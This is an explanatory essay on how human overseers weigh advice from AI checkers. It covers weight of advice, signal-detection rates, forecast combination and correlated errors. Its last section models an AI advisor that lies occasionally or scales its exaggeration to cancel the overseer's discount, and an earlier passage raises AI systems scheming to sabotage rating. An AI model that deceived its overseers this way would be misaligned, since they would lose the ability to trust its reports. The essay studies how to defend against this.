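# How human overseers weight AI advice, and when discounting it helps

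## Oversight as a problem of taking advice

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, judges what an AI system has written or is about to do and can reject it. As outputs grow longer and more technical, overseers increasingly get help from a second AI system, which examines the same output and gives its opinion. The overseer then has to combine that opinion with their own judgment to reach a decision.

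A reviewer reads one sentence from a chatbot's answer and must mark it accurate or inaccurate. The reviewer looks up the claim, leans towards "inaccurate", and then sees that an AI checker has marked it "accurate". The reviewer can keep their judgment, switch, or just become less sure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters this task with sentences from Google's Gemini. The checker here is the advisor, which means any person or AI whose judgment the overseer sees before deciding.

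The harm from a mistaken judgment depends on how the judgment is used. Developers train models towards the behaviour that human raters score highly, so a wrong rating pushes the model slightly towards the wrong behaviour. A lawyer or engineer who checks an answer before using it risks one bad filing or one bad piece of code. The overseer of an agent, an AI system that runs commands or sends messages by itself, approves or blocks actions, some of which can't be undone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of test tasks that includes factual answers, agents' plans that may be unsafe, and transcripts in which a model may be deceiving someone.

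*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to let an AI checker decide alone. The checker may share blind spots with the system it monitors, and inputs built to deceive may fool it. People have weaknesses too, but theirs may be different, and the case for combining human and AI judgment depends on whether they are.

### The judge-advisor experiment

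Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before the advisor was a machine. Their standard design is the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is simply the person who decides. The version in Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, runs like this:

1. Students answer 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each they type a best estimate, plus a low and a high bound that they think will contain the truth 95% of the time.
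2. The same questions come round again. Beside each one the student sees their own earlier estimate (1905, in Yaniv's sample question) and the estimate of "advisor K" (1830). The computer draws the advice at random from 50 estimates that other people gave in an earlier study.
3. The student types a final estimate. Nobody reveals the right answers along the way, and each final estimate with a better than average accuracy score earns a small bonus.

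Because the first estimate is on record, the experimenter can see what the advice changed. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, write as

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that the sentence is accurate at 40%, the checker puts it at 60%, and the reviewer settles on 46%. The reviewer has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the checker's figure, which is a weight of 0.3. The final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted it fully. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who first guessed 1905 and was then told 1830 would have needed a weight of 0.48 to reach the right year.

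The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a trivial adjustment produces a large weight. For example, moving from 40 to 41 on advice of 42 gives 0.5. A reviewer who reacts against advice of 60 by dropping from 40 to 36 gets −0.2 on the signed formula. Yaniv's version uses the absolute values of the two distances, and he treats the weight as well defined only when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice.

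Average weights can also be ambiguous. A mean of 0.3 could describe a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one in which three people in ten adopt it and seven decline it. Himmelstein and Budescu model declining, adopting and compromising as separate acts, each with its own probability.

### When the answer is yes or no

The reviewer who moved from 40% to 46% still thinks the sentence is more likely wrong than right, so a form that offers only "accurate" and "inaccurate" would not record the shift. With only two possible answers, the weight given to advice in a single case can only be 0 or 1. Researchers therefore measure it by counting over many cases.

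In a hypothetical case, the reviewer and the checker separately judge the same 100 sentences. They agree on 70, getting 60 right and 10 wrong. They disagree on the other 30. Only two verdicts are possible, so one of them must be right each time, the checker on 20 sentences and the reviewer on 10. The reviewer then looks at the checker's verdicts and reconsiders those 30.

| Who was right at first | Reviewer keeps own verdict | Reviewer switches to the checker's |
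|---|---|---|
| Checker (20 sentences) | 8 (under-reliance) | 12 (right advice followed) |
| Reviewer (10 sentences) | 7 (wrong advice rejected) | 3 (over-reliance) |

Two rates now replace the weight. The reviewer followed right advice 12 times in 20, a rate of 0.6, and wrong advice 3 times in 10, a rate of 0.3. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate, terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. A single combined rate would not show that the reviewer followed right advice more often than wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines one such rate, the "switch fraction", as the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Here it is 15 out of 30, or 0.5, about the same as for a reviewer who flipped a coin at every disagreement.

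From the two rates come two traits of the person receiving advice. Advice discrimination is how well they tell right advice from wrong. Acceptance bias is how ready they are to accept advice whatever its quality. In signal detection theory the usual formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is about 0.78 and c about 0.14. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad, and a positive c, confusingly, means a leaning towards rejection. The coin-flipper has zero on both.

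Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Researchers agree on these definitions but count cases differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves "over-reliance" for people who began with the right answer and abandoned it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe an older and broader convention that also includes people who began wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. In the example, the narrow count gives 3 cases out of 10. The broad count gives 13 out of 20 because it adds the ten sentences on which both the person and the AI were wrong from the start, where it is hard to tell what effect the advice had. Jain and colleagues instead take the cases the AI got wrong and ask whether people with the assistant did worse on them than people without it. Two studies can therefore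 report very different over-reliance figures for much the same behaviour.

The narrow count needs a first verdict, and plenty of real oversight never produces one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the sequential set-up, where the person commits before seeing advice, from the concurrent one, where the task and the recommendation arrive together. They study the concurrent set-up, partly because it is closer to many workplaces and partly because a person who has already committed may cling to the first guess. In that set-up, when reviewer and checker both end on "accurate", nobody can tell whether the checker had any influence. A single before-and-after comparison also misses most of how a chatbot influences a user in conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible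 AI*, point out that this influence builds up over many turns, and that a user may accept one part of an answer while doubting another.

### Reasons to give advice less weight

Discounting advice means giving it less weight than one's own first judgment, which is any weight below 0.5 on the numerical scale. People generally discount advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) found that they move about a third of the way towards the advisor on average. Whether they are right to discount advice depends on the advisor, and there are three different reasons to discount it.

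**The advisor is less accurate.** If the checker is right on fewer sentences than the reviewer, its verdicts deserve less weight. How much less depends partly on error correlation, the tendency of the two to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. In the example, the reviewer working alone is wrong on 30 sentences and the checker working alone is wrong on 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6 of the same sentences. They are both wrong on 10, so their errors overlap somewhat, and the checker's agreement is weaker evidence that the reviewer is right than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

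**The advisor's confidence is hard to read.** A checker that is right 80% of the time is wrong on one sentence in five. Its stated confidence could help the reviewer find those errors, but it has to be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right, so about 80% of the verdicts marked "80% sure" should be correct. Resolution is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A checker that is right on 80% of sentences and marks every verdict "80% sure" has perfect calibration but no resolution, so its confidence doesn't help the reviewer decide which sentences to check more carefully. A checker that attaches 99% to every right verdict and 95% to every wrong one has terrible calibration, but a reviewer who had learned the pattern could catch every mistake.

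Shi and colleagues measure the two separately. They measure resolution with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Some papers call resolution metacognitive sensitivity. Others call it "discrimination", which is easy to confuse with advice discrimination, a property of the person receiving the advice rather than of the advisor's confidence. Even when confidence scores have high resolution, a reviewer who doesn't know how to use them can fail to benefit.

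**The advisor's aims differ from the overseer's.** A strategic advisor, like a salesman on commission, chooses its advice for its effect on the decision rather than for its accuracy. Jain and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable AI systems will learn to scheme and to sabotage the rating process. This ground for discounting differs from the other two because the usual evidence loses its value. An honest checker's record on the last thousand sentences is a fair guide to the next one, but a strategic checker could be accurate 999 times so that the reviewer believes it on the thousandth, and its stated confidence would serve the same purpose. The reviewer needs to know what the advisor stands to gain from this particular verdict.

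People also discount advice for a reason that has little to do with the advisor's quality. Yaniv suggests that their own opinion feels better supported because they can recall the evidence behind it but have no access to the thinking behind someone else's. When this leads them to discount advice more than its accuracy warrants, it is called egocentric discounting. (Kämmer and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any tendency to put more weight on one's own estimate than on the advisor's.) A weight of 0.3 is not enough to show egocentric discounting, because it might be too low for a good checker but generous for a bad one.

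### Weighting in the head and weighting by rule

A procedure can also do the weighting that the reviewer has so far done in their head, case by case. Software could take the reviewer's 40% and the checker's 60%, give the checker's figure a weight of 0.3, and record 46%, without showing the reviewer the checker's figure.

Confidence routing is a common rule of this sort. It uses the AI's answer where the AI's confidence is above some threshold and a human's answer everywhere else. Xu and colleagues call it hybridization, as do Jain and colleagues. Berger and colleagues study a rule that needs no confidence scores, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

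People who weigh advice in their heads need advice discrimination, while a rule that keeps the judgments separate only requires them to be good at the task itself. But if a reviewer discovers that the checker has confused two people with the same name in a particular sentence, the rule cannot use that information. The choice of rule also affects how much control people keep. In the tie-break procedure, at least one person has independently reached every verdict that goes through. Under confidence routing, nobody looks at the high-confidence cases, so people control them only by choosing the threshold.

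### What counts as success

The goal of any of these arrangements is complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Many studies use a weaker standard. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some compare the assisted human only with the unaided human.

Of the 100 sentences, the reviewer judges 70 correctly alone and 79 with the checker's advice: the 60 on which both were right, the 12 good switches and the 7 on which the reviewer rightly held firm. The advice adds nine correct verdicts, but the checker alone gets 80. A reviewer who copied every verdict without reading a sentence would also get 80, beating the unaided reviewer by ten while contributing nothing. Improving on the unaided reviewer therefore doesn't show that the reviewer adds anything to the checker, so Schoeffer and colleagues define complementarity by comparison with the AI working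 alone. That is the harder comparison only when the AI is stronger than the human, so a full test compares the assisted human with both the AI alone and the human alone.

The lower bar is useful where the law requires a person to decide. The checker can't be used alone there, so the practical question is whether showing the person its verdict helps. Even then, if the pair does worse than the checker would alone, the person is rejecting some of the checker's correct answers.

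In the example the gap is small. The pair would reach 81 if the reviewer made 14 of the 20 possible good switches instead of 12, or kept the right answer on two of the three sentences where they gave it up. Perfect choices between the two verdicts would bring the pair to at most 90, because both verdicts are wrong on the remaining ten sentences.

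## Theory: the best weight for an honest advisor

Suppose an AI system has written a report with several hundred references, and an overseer checks a sample of them to estimate how many in the whole report are faulty. An honest but fallible AI advisor then gives its own estimate. Over many such reports, the overseer's estimates are off by about 10 and the advisor's by about 8, and neither's are too high or too low on average. How far should the overseer move toward the advisor's estimate?

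"About 10" here refers to the error spread, which is the square root of the average squared miss over many reports. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. H is the overseer's spread, A is the advisor's, and r is the correlation between their errors. An r of 0 means that the overseer's miss on a report gives no clue to the advisor's, and an r of 1 means that they always miss in the same direction and in proportion.

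### The best weight

If the advice gets weight w, the final error is a mixture of the two separate errors, and its average square is

(1 − w)² H² + w² A² + 2w(1 − w) rHA

The first two terms show why combining helps. At a weight of one half each squared error shrinks to a quarter, so two equally good estimates with unrelated errors give an average with half the squared error of either. The third term comes from the errors they share. Plotted against w the whole expression is a U-shaped curve, and setting its slope to zero finds the bottom:

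best weight on advice = (H² − rHA) / (H² + A² − 2rHA)

The formula goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version for any number of forecasts.

With H = 10, A = 8 and r = 0, the best weight is 100/164, or 0.61, and the final error falls to 6.25. This is complementarity, since the error is lower than either member's alone. The overseer can miss the best weight by a wide margin and still beat both members, because the error equals the advisor's own 8 at weights of 0.22 and 1 and is lower everywhere between them.

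So an overseer who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 ends with an error of 7.4. This weight is far lower than the advisor's accuracy warrants, and it achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over the advisor alone. But the result is still more accurate than either the overseer or the advisor alone, so egocentric discounting and complementarity can occur together.

If both estimates are unbiased, the formula gives advice a weight below one half exactly when the advisor's errors are more spread out than the overseer's, however correlated the errors are. Kämmer and colleagues found an average weight of about a third. That weight would be best if the two sets of errors were uncorrelated and the advisor's were typically about 1.4 times as large as the overseer's.

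All this assumes that neither estimate is biased. Yaniv et al. (2012) split an estimate into the truth, random error and a constant bias, and averaging is sure to reduce only the random part. If both estimates were 5 too high, that would add 25 to the squared error at every weight. If only the advisor's estimate were 5 too high and the overseer didn't know, the best weight would drop from 0.61 to 0.53. An overseer who did know could subtract 5 and go back to 0.61.

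### When the two share evidence

Correlation eats into these gains quickly. The table keeps H = 10 and A = 8.

| Error correlation | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.5 | Error at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.25 | 6.40 | 7.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 7.33 | 7.55 | 8.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8.54 | 9.04 |

An overseer who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 is more accurate than the advisor alone only while the correlation between their errors is below about 0.28. With equal weighting, the limit is about 0.58. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is 1, which means that the overseer should adopt the advice because their own estimate adds nothing.

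*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that helps explain that 0.8. It treats the human and the AI as each averaging some of the clues in a common pool. Our overseer might have seen 64 clues and the advisor 100, all equally informative. If the two sets don't overlap, r is 0. If they share 32 clues, r is 0.4. If the advisor has seen all 64 of the overseer's clues and 36 more, r is 0.8, and the overseer has nothing to add.

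(The formula itself allows higher correlations. At 0.9 the best weight is 1.4, so the overseer should move past the advice and out the other side, because the two tend to err in the same direction and the overseer errs further. The arithmetic is right, but the gain is tiny, from 8 to 7.8, and nobody knows a correlation precisely enough to try it.)

Correlation between the overseer's and advisor's errors is a reason to discount advice only when the advisor is less accurate than the overseer. If we swap the numbers, so that the overseer misses by 8 and the advisor by 10, the best weight on advice falls from 0.39 with no correlation to 0.32 at r = 0.4 and zero at r = 0.8. When the advisor is more accurate, the same correlation raises the weight.

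People often overlook the overlap altogether. They treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. For example, the overseer who misses by 8 might consult the weaker advisor, with r = 0.8. If they assume the errors are unrelated, they will give the advice a weight of 0.39, and their error will rise to 8.3. They would have done better to ignore the advice, even though the advisor is honest and they know exactly how accurate it is.

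Amin and colleagues model what happens if people keep making this mistake as AI improves. Where overlap is low, AI advice helps from the start. Where it is intermediate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a stronger one makes the pair better than either alone, and an even stronger one does best alone. Where overlap is high, showing people the advice is never the best arrangement. In their model, the share of the AI's clues that the human already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves, because the AI draws new clues from the same accessible pool. This assumption could fail if a new model gets access to new kinds of data, and it's probably the one most worth checking in any particular workplace.

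### When nobody knows the accuracies

Unlike the overseer in the example, real overseers mostly don't know both error spreads. Equal weighting is a surprisingly good choice for them because the error curve is flat near its lowest point. A weight that differs from the best one by d adds d²(H² + A² − 2rHA) to the squared error. In the example with r = 0, a weight of 0.5 is off by 0.11, which adds about 2 to a squared error of 39 and raises the error from 6.25 to 6.40.

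Equal weighting beats the better of two independent estimates as long as the worse one's error spread is less than about 1.7 times the other's. To improve on equal weighting, an overseer has to estimate this ratio, which is hard. With the spreads in the example and normally distributed errors, there is roughly a one in six chance that the overseer will wrongly appear more accurate than the advisor, even after both have been scored on 20 past reports. Overseers may also overestimate their own accuracy. If an overseer underestimates the ratio of their own squared error to the advisor's by a factor of three, they will give the advice a weight of 0.34 and end with an error of 7.1, compared with 6.4 under equal weighting.

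Forecasters have faced the same problem for decades and call it the "forecast combination puzzle". Weights fitted to past accuracy should beat a plain average but often do worse. Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, against far more elaborate methods. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) notes that when the weights are uncertain, "optimal" ones may not even improve on the individual forecasts. Forecasters usually have to estimate weights for many sources, whereas an overseer with one advisor has only one weight to estimate, so a good track record should be more useful here than the puzzle suggests.

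Equal weighting assumes that the advisor is roughly as good as the overseer, but the overseer may not be sure of that. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a decision-maker who knows everything except how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. This is realistic. A scientist can ask a model to predict the results of a thousand experiments and immediately see how closely its predictions match their own, but they have to run the experiments to find out which predictions were right.

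Byun and Wilder look for a way of using the AI that is guaranteed to help across the whole range of qualities the scientist thinks possible. Their rule works like this:

1. Predict the AI's estimate from your own, using the known relation between the two.
2. Take the remainder, the part of the AI's estimate that you could not have predicted.
3. Move your estimate by a small, cautious fraction of that remainder.

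The rule is safe if the remainder is sure to point toward the truth. When the scientist's and the AI's errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, a minimal link between the AI's estimates and the truth guarantees this. Positive correlation removes the guarantee, because the two might agree because they both track the truth or because they make the same mistakes, and nobody can tell which without knowing the truth. The scientist can then rely on the AI only if it is certain to be better, or their own judgment is noisier, in proportion to the correlation. If the AI's quality were known, any new information in its estimates would help.

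They also measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. It was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The 0.96 correlation doesn't prove that people and models think alike.

Two forecasters who answer about 50% to every question are each off by about half in the same direction every time, so their errors correlate almost perfectly regardless of what they know. The raw human forecasts in that set scored no better than a constant 50%. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. One that told the model to argue against the consensus cut the ForecastBench correlation to 0.50 and the survey-experiment correlation to −0.34. No other prompt made a correlation negative, and the gains from combining the model's answers with people's stayed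 small throughout.

### Yes-or-no judgments

When the answer is yes or no, the hit rate and the false alarm rate (how often the overseer follows right and wrong advice in disagreements) take the place of the weight. Berger and colleagues turn them into a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives advice. Write h for the human's accuracy alone and a for the AI's. If their errors are independent, and nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them, then

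accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − h) × a × hit rate

The three terms cover the cases where both were right at the start, where only the human was right and kept their answer, and where only the AI was right and the human switched to its answer.

Suppose a human is right 75% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time. Both are right in 63.75% of cases, only the AI in 21.25%, only the human in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Suppose also that when they disagree, the human follows 34% of right advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice, the average rates in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. The human is then right in 63.75% + 7.2% + 9%, or about 80%, of cases, which is five points better than without the advice but five points worse than the AI.

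To beat the AI while still rejecting 80% of wrong advice, this person would have to follow about 58% of right advice. Perfect choices would take them to 96%.

Following more right advice without following more wrong advice takes skill, though, and a person can't just decide to have it. It therefore helps to separate advice discrimination (d′) from acceptance bias (c). The rates of 34% and 20% correspond to a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, meaning weak discrimination and a strong bias toward rejection. The next table shows the final accuracy for the same human and AI when each trait changes separately.

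| Acceptance bias | d′ = 0.43 | d′ = 1.0 | d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (c = 0.63) | 80.0% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 82.8% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
| Accepting (c = −0.63) | 84.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% |

A sceptical person needs a d′ of nearly 1.4, about three times the starting value of 0.43, to beat the AI. A person whose d′ stays at 0.43 can gain almost as much just by accepting more advice, but this gain soon reaches its limit. The best possible bias at that d′ is to accept about 96% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice, which yields 85.2% accuracy, only 0.2 points more than the AI alone.

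A person with no discrimination accepts right and wrong advice equally often, so their accuracy rises in a straight line from 75% if they never accept advice to 85% if they always do. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for people who see the case and the advice together. They show that without some ability to tell right advice from wrong, people's expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's. They also show that beating the AI requires a minimum level of agreement with it. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the person must agree with it on more than 70% of cases. The person who got 80% above agrees with it on 77%, which meets this requirement, but they are still less accurate than the AI because they don't choose well enough when to disagree.

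A sceptical bias is best when the human is more accurate than the AI, because the human is then right in most disagreements. With the accuracies swapped, so that the human has 85% and the AI 75%, the sceptical person gets 84.6% at d′ = 0.43 and the neutral one gets 82.8%. Even the sceptical person would do slightly better to ignore the advice, and only someone still more sceptical would benefit from it. When the human and the AI are equally accurate, a neutral bias is best.

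If approving an unsafe action is much worse than blocking a safe one, the overseer should lean toward "unsafe", whether the warning came from the advisor or from their own reading. This doesn't mean they should be more sceptical of the advisor whenever mistakes are dangerous. If the overseer thinks an action is safe and the advisor says it isn't, the overseer has a reason to give that advice more weight than usual.

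Correlated errors also make it harder for the human to beat the AI. Suppose the human is still right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, but both are wrong on 10% of cases instead of 3.75%, which is an error correlation of about 0.4. The human is now right in only a quarter of disagreements. If they still reject 80% of wrong advice, they must follow 73% of right advice to beat the AI, up from 58%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold of error correlation above which no confidence-based combination can beat the better member. Its example is a pair of radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If training at the same institution gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, they probably can't gain anything by combining their judgments, but at 0.4 they can.

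### Weighing confidence case by case

So far the overseer has given the advisor one weight for all cases. With only two verdicts and fixed accuracies, a rule that weighs them by accuracy always sides with the more accurate party, so the other's verdict never affects the decision. The human can improve the decisions only if there are cases where they are more likely to be right than the advisor, and confidence is a way to find those cases.

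The standard method combines two people's judgments of a claim by multiplying their odds. It assumes that the claim was equally likely to be true or false to begin with and that their evidence is independent. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a sentence is accurate (2 to 3) and a checker says 90% (9 to 1), the combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If both say 80%, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas any weighted average would be 80%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, called log-odds. A more confident opinion counts for more because its log-odds are further from zero.

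When a claim does not start at even odds, the combined estimate should count the starting odds only once. Amin and colleagues give a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag multiplies the odds by 70. One flag raises the probability from 0.1% to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Averaging the two opinions would leave it at 6.5%. Multiplying the odds from the two 6.5% opinions, as if the disease had started at even odds, would be even worse. The result would be 0.5%, so a second flag would seem to make the disease less likely.

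The method assumes that the AI has evidence the doctor lacks. If the AI only reread the scan that the doctor had already read, its flag adds no information and the probability should stay at 6.5%, but a doctor who multiplied anyway would believe 83%. The method also assumes that the stated confidence is calibrated. Suppose a checker reports 99% confidence in verdicts that are right 85% of the time, and a reviewer's own estimate that a verdict is right is 10%. Using the stated confidence would raise that estimate to 92%, while using the checker's real accuracy would raise it to only 39%, so the reviewer would accept a verdict that is probably wrong.

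Confidence routing is a simpler, cruder version in which a human decides the cases where the AI's confidence is low. For example, an AI that is right 85% of the time might be right on 99% of an easy half of cases and 71% of a hard half, with its confidence score separating the two. If a human who is right 75% of the time takes over the hard half, overall accuracy rises to 87%, provided the human is still right 75% of the time on those cases. If they are hard for people too and the human is right on only 65% of them, the AI should keep them, because handing them over lowers overall accuracy.

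### When checking costs effort

In every calculation above, the overseer's own judgment came free. In practice it takes time, and a person may follow bad advice because working out the answer isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this as a choice between accepting the AI's answer unchecked and solving the case alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ whether or not the answer is right. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's answer when

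AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.2. The last term is then 0.1. Someone who would be right 84% of the time working alone will accept the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time, even if they know both figures and reason correctly. The gap in accuracy they will accept grows as checking takes more effort or the answer matters less to them, and it disappears only when checking takes no effort.

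Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether it is one depends on whose interests count. An employer who pays for the overseer's time may gladly accept a few errors to save some of it. The problem arises when a wrong approval harms someone else and the overseer's pay doesn't reflect that harm. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that the person worked out alone. A bonus equal to λ divided by the person's chance of being right, about 0.24 in this example, restores the threshold to a direct comparison of accuracies.

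In a test of this idea, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each shown with an AI's label and confidence. One group earned a flat reward per right answer. Another got a smaller reward plus a bonus for each image they solved alone. For a third group, the bonus applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. People accepted the AI's label without trying to classify the image themselves on 51% of images with the flat reward, 13% with the bonus on every image, and 20% with the bonus on low-confidence images only.

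Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% with flat pay, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. These differences are significant in the paper's weighted tests, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, which would ordinarily be well within chance. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 50% to 57% on the images where people tend to outperform the AI. With the general bonus, participants chose "solve" and then submitted the AI's own label 45% of the time, against 17% with flat pay, and several said they did it for the money. So part of the measured fall in reliance came from participants who were still using the AI's answer.

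### What the formulas leave out

The formulas take the accuracies, the correlation and the rates of following advice as given, and do not predict how a particular overseer will behave. The 34% hit rate comes from particular people using particular systems, and may change when the AI improves or the overseer gets tired. The formulas also don't show how to reach the 58% target above.

Measuring these inputs takes more cases than one might think. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven. A person who follows seven of its recommendations picked at random, and overrides the other three, will beat the AI 18% of the time. A small trial could easily make that person look like a valuable overseer. Scoring anyone also requires the right answers, which in oversight may be missing for the same long or technical outputs that made people want an advisor.

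Squared error and plain accuracy also penalize errors in both directions equally. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so 0.61 could be the wrong weight for an overseer who would much rather overestimate the number of faulty references than underestimate it.

Finally, the formulas assume that the advisor's errors are accidental, so they may be more common on hard cases but don't depend on what the overseer will do with the advice. This assumption fails if the advisor has its own aims.

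## Theory: the best weight for an advisor with its own aims

Suppose the advisor who estimates faulty references is honest on 98% of reports, with the same error spread of 8, and lies on the other 2%. When it lies, it adds 100 to its estimate or subtracts 100, equally often, and the overseer can't tell which estimates are lies. The overseer's own error spread is still 10.

The square of 100 is 10,000, and 2% of that is 200, so the advisor's mean squared error rises from 64 to 264. The best weight therefore falls from 0.61 to 100/364, or 0.27. An overseer who kept using 0.61 would have an error of 10.7, which is worse than ignoring the advice, while one who used 0.27 would have an error of 8.5. A weight of 0.3, which was far too low for the honest advisor, is close to the best weight for an advisor that lies one time in fifty.

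The lower weight raises the error on honest reports from 6.25 to 7.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one. If the harm grows in proportion to the miss rather than to its square, the best weight falls only to about 0.51.

### Discounting as an evolved habit

People discount advice even in experiments where the advisor has no reason to lie. They may be bringing a habit from a world where some advisors do. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery (2021) simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations to test whether such a habit could evolve.

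Each agent makes 60 decisions in its life. For each one it forms its own estimate, receives another agent's, and averages the two with a fixed weight inherited from its parent. Agents whose decisions were more accurate tend to leave more offspring, and about one newborn in a hundred gets a slightly different weight. The populations start with a weight of 0.45 on their own estimates. When the advice is honest and the agents are equally able, this weight rises slowly to 0.5 and stays there.

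In the scenario with misleading advice, an advisor occasionally reports a figure that is on the opposite side of the truth from its own estimate and further from the truth by three times its own error spread. When this happened in only 0.6% to 0.9% of cases, the populations evolved until agents put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, about what experimenters have seen in people. At those rates, 58% to 70% of agents would never receive misleading advice.

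Self-weights reached the same range even in a scenario where the advice was honest but had about 30% more noise than the agent's own estimate. In another scenario, equally able and well-meaning agents judged whether a number was above or below 50 and reported their confidence. Half of them inflated it, and each agent interpreted the others' reports on its own scale. Self-weights also rose above one half here, because agents often misread how sure their advisors were.

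For the settings Jaquiery describes, the squared-error formula puts the best self-weight at only about 0.53 with misleading advice and 0.6 with noisy advice, so these evolved weights are not the best possible. The simulations therefore make a better case for discounting advice somewhat than for discounting it as much as people do.

Several modelling choices also favour discounting. The agents get no feedback, can't learn which advisors are reliable, and don't notice when advice is absurd, so a lower weight is their only defence. The lies are extreme, and Jaquiery expects that more plausible ones would have to be more common to have the same effect. The breeding rule matters too, because if only the best agent in each generation reproduced, it would probably be a fully trusting agent that happened never to meet a lie. One choice works against discounting, which is that the simulated liars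 gain nothing by lying. If they benefited, lying would spread and the case for discounting would be stronger.

### An advisor that knows the discount

The lies considered so far had a fixed size. But an advisor that knows how much the overseer will discount its advice can adjust the size of its lies accordingly.

Suppose the overseer's first estimate is 50, the overseer gives advice a weight of 0.3, and the advisor wants the final estimate to be 60. It needs to report

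60 + (60 − 50) × 0.7/0.3 = 83.3

and the overseer, moving 30% of the way from 50 to 83.3, lands on 60. If the overseer cuts the weight to 0.1, the advisor reports 150. An honest advisor who believes the answer is 60 says 60, and moves the overseer only to 53. The fixed discount has taken influence away from the honest advisor and none from the strategic one.

The scale limits how much an advisor can gain by exaggerating. If the scale stops at 100, an overseer who starts at 50 and uses a weight of 0.3 can't end above 65. The advisor also has to know the weight to exaggerate by the right amount. A report of 83.3 moves this overseer to 60 if the weight is 0.3, but only to 56.7 if it is 0.2, so an advisor that overestimates the weight loses some of its influence but can still keep much of it.

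Discounting protects the overseer much better when the advisor faces a larger penalty for a larger exaggeration, for example because a wilder figure is more likely to prompt an investigation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor whose loss is the squared distance between the decision and its target, plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its report and some reference figure. If the reference is an honest answer of 50 and the penalty rate is 0.09, an advisor given a weight of 0.3 reports 66.7 and moves the overseer to 55, halfway to its target of 60. At a weight of 0.1, it reports 60 and moves the overseer only to 51.

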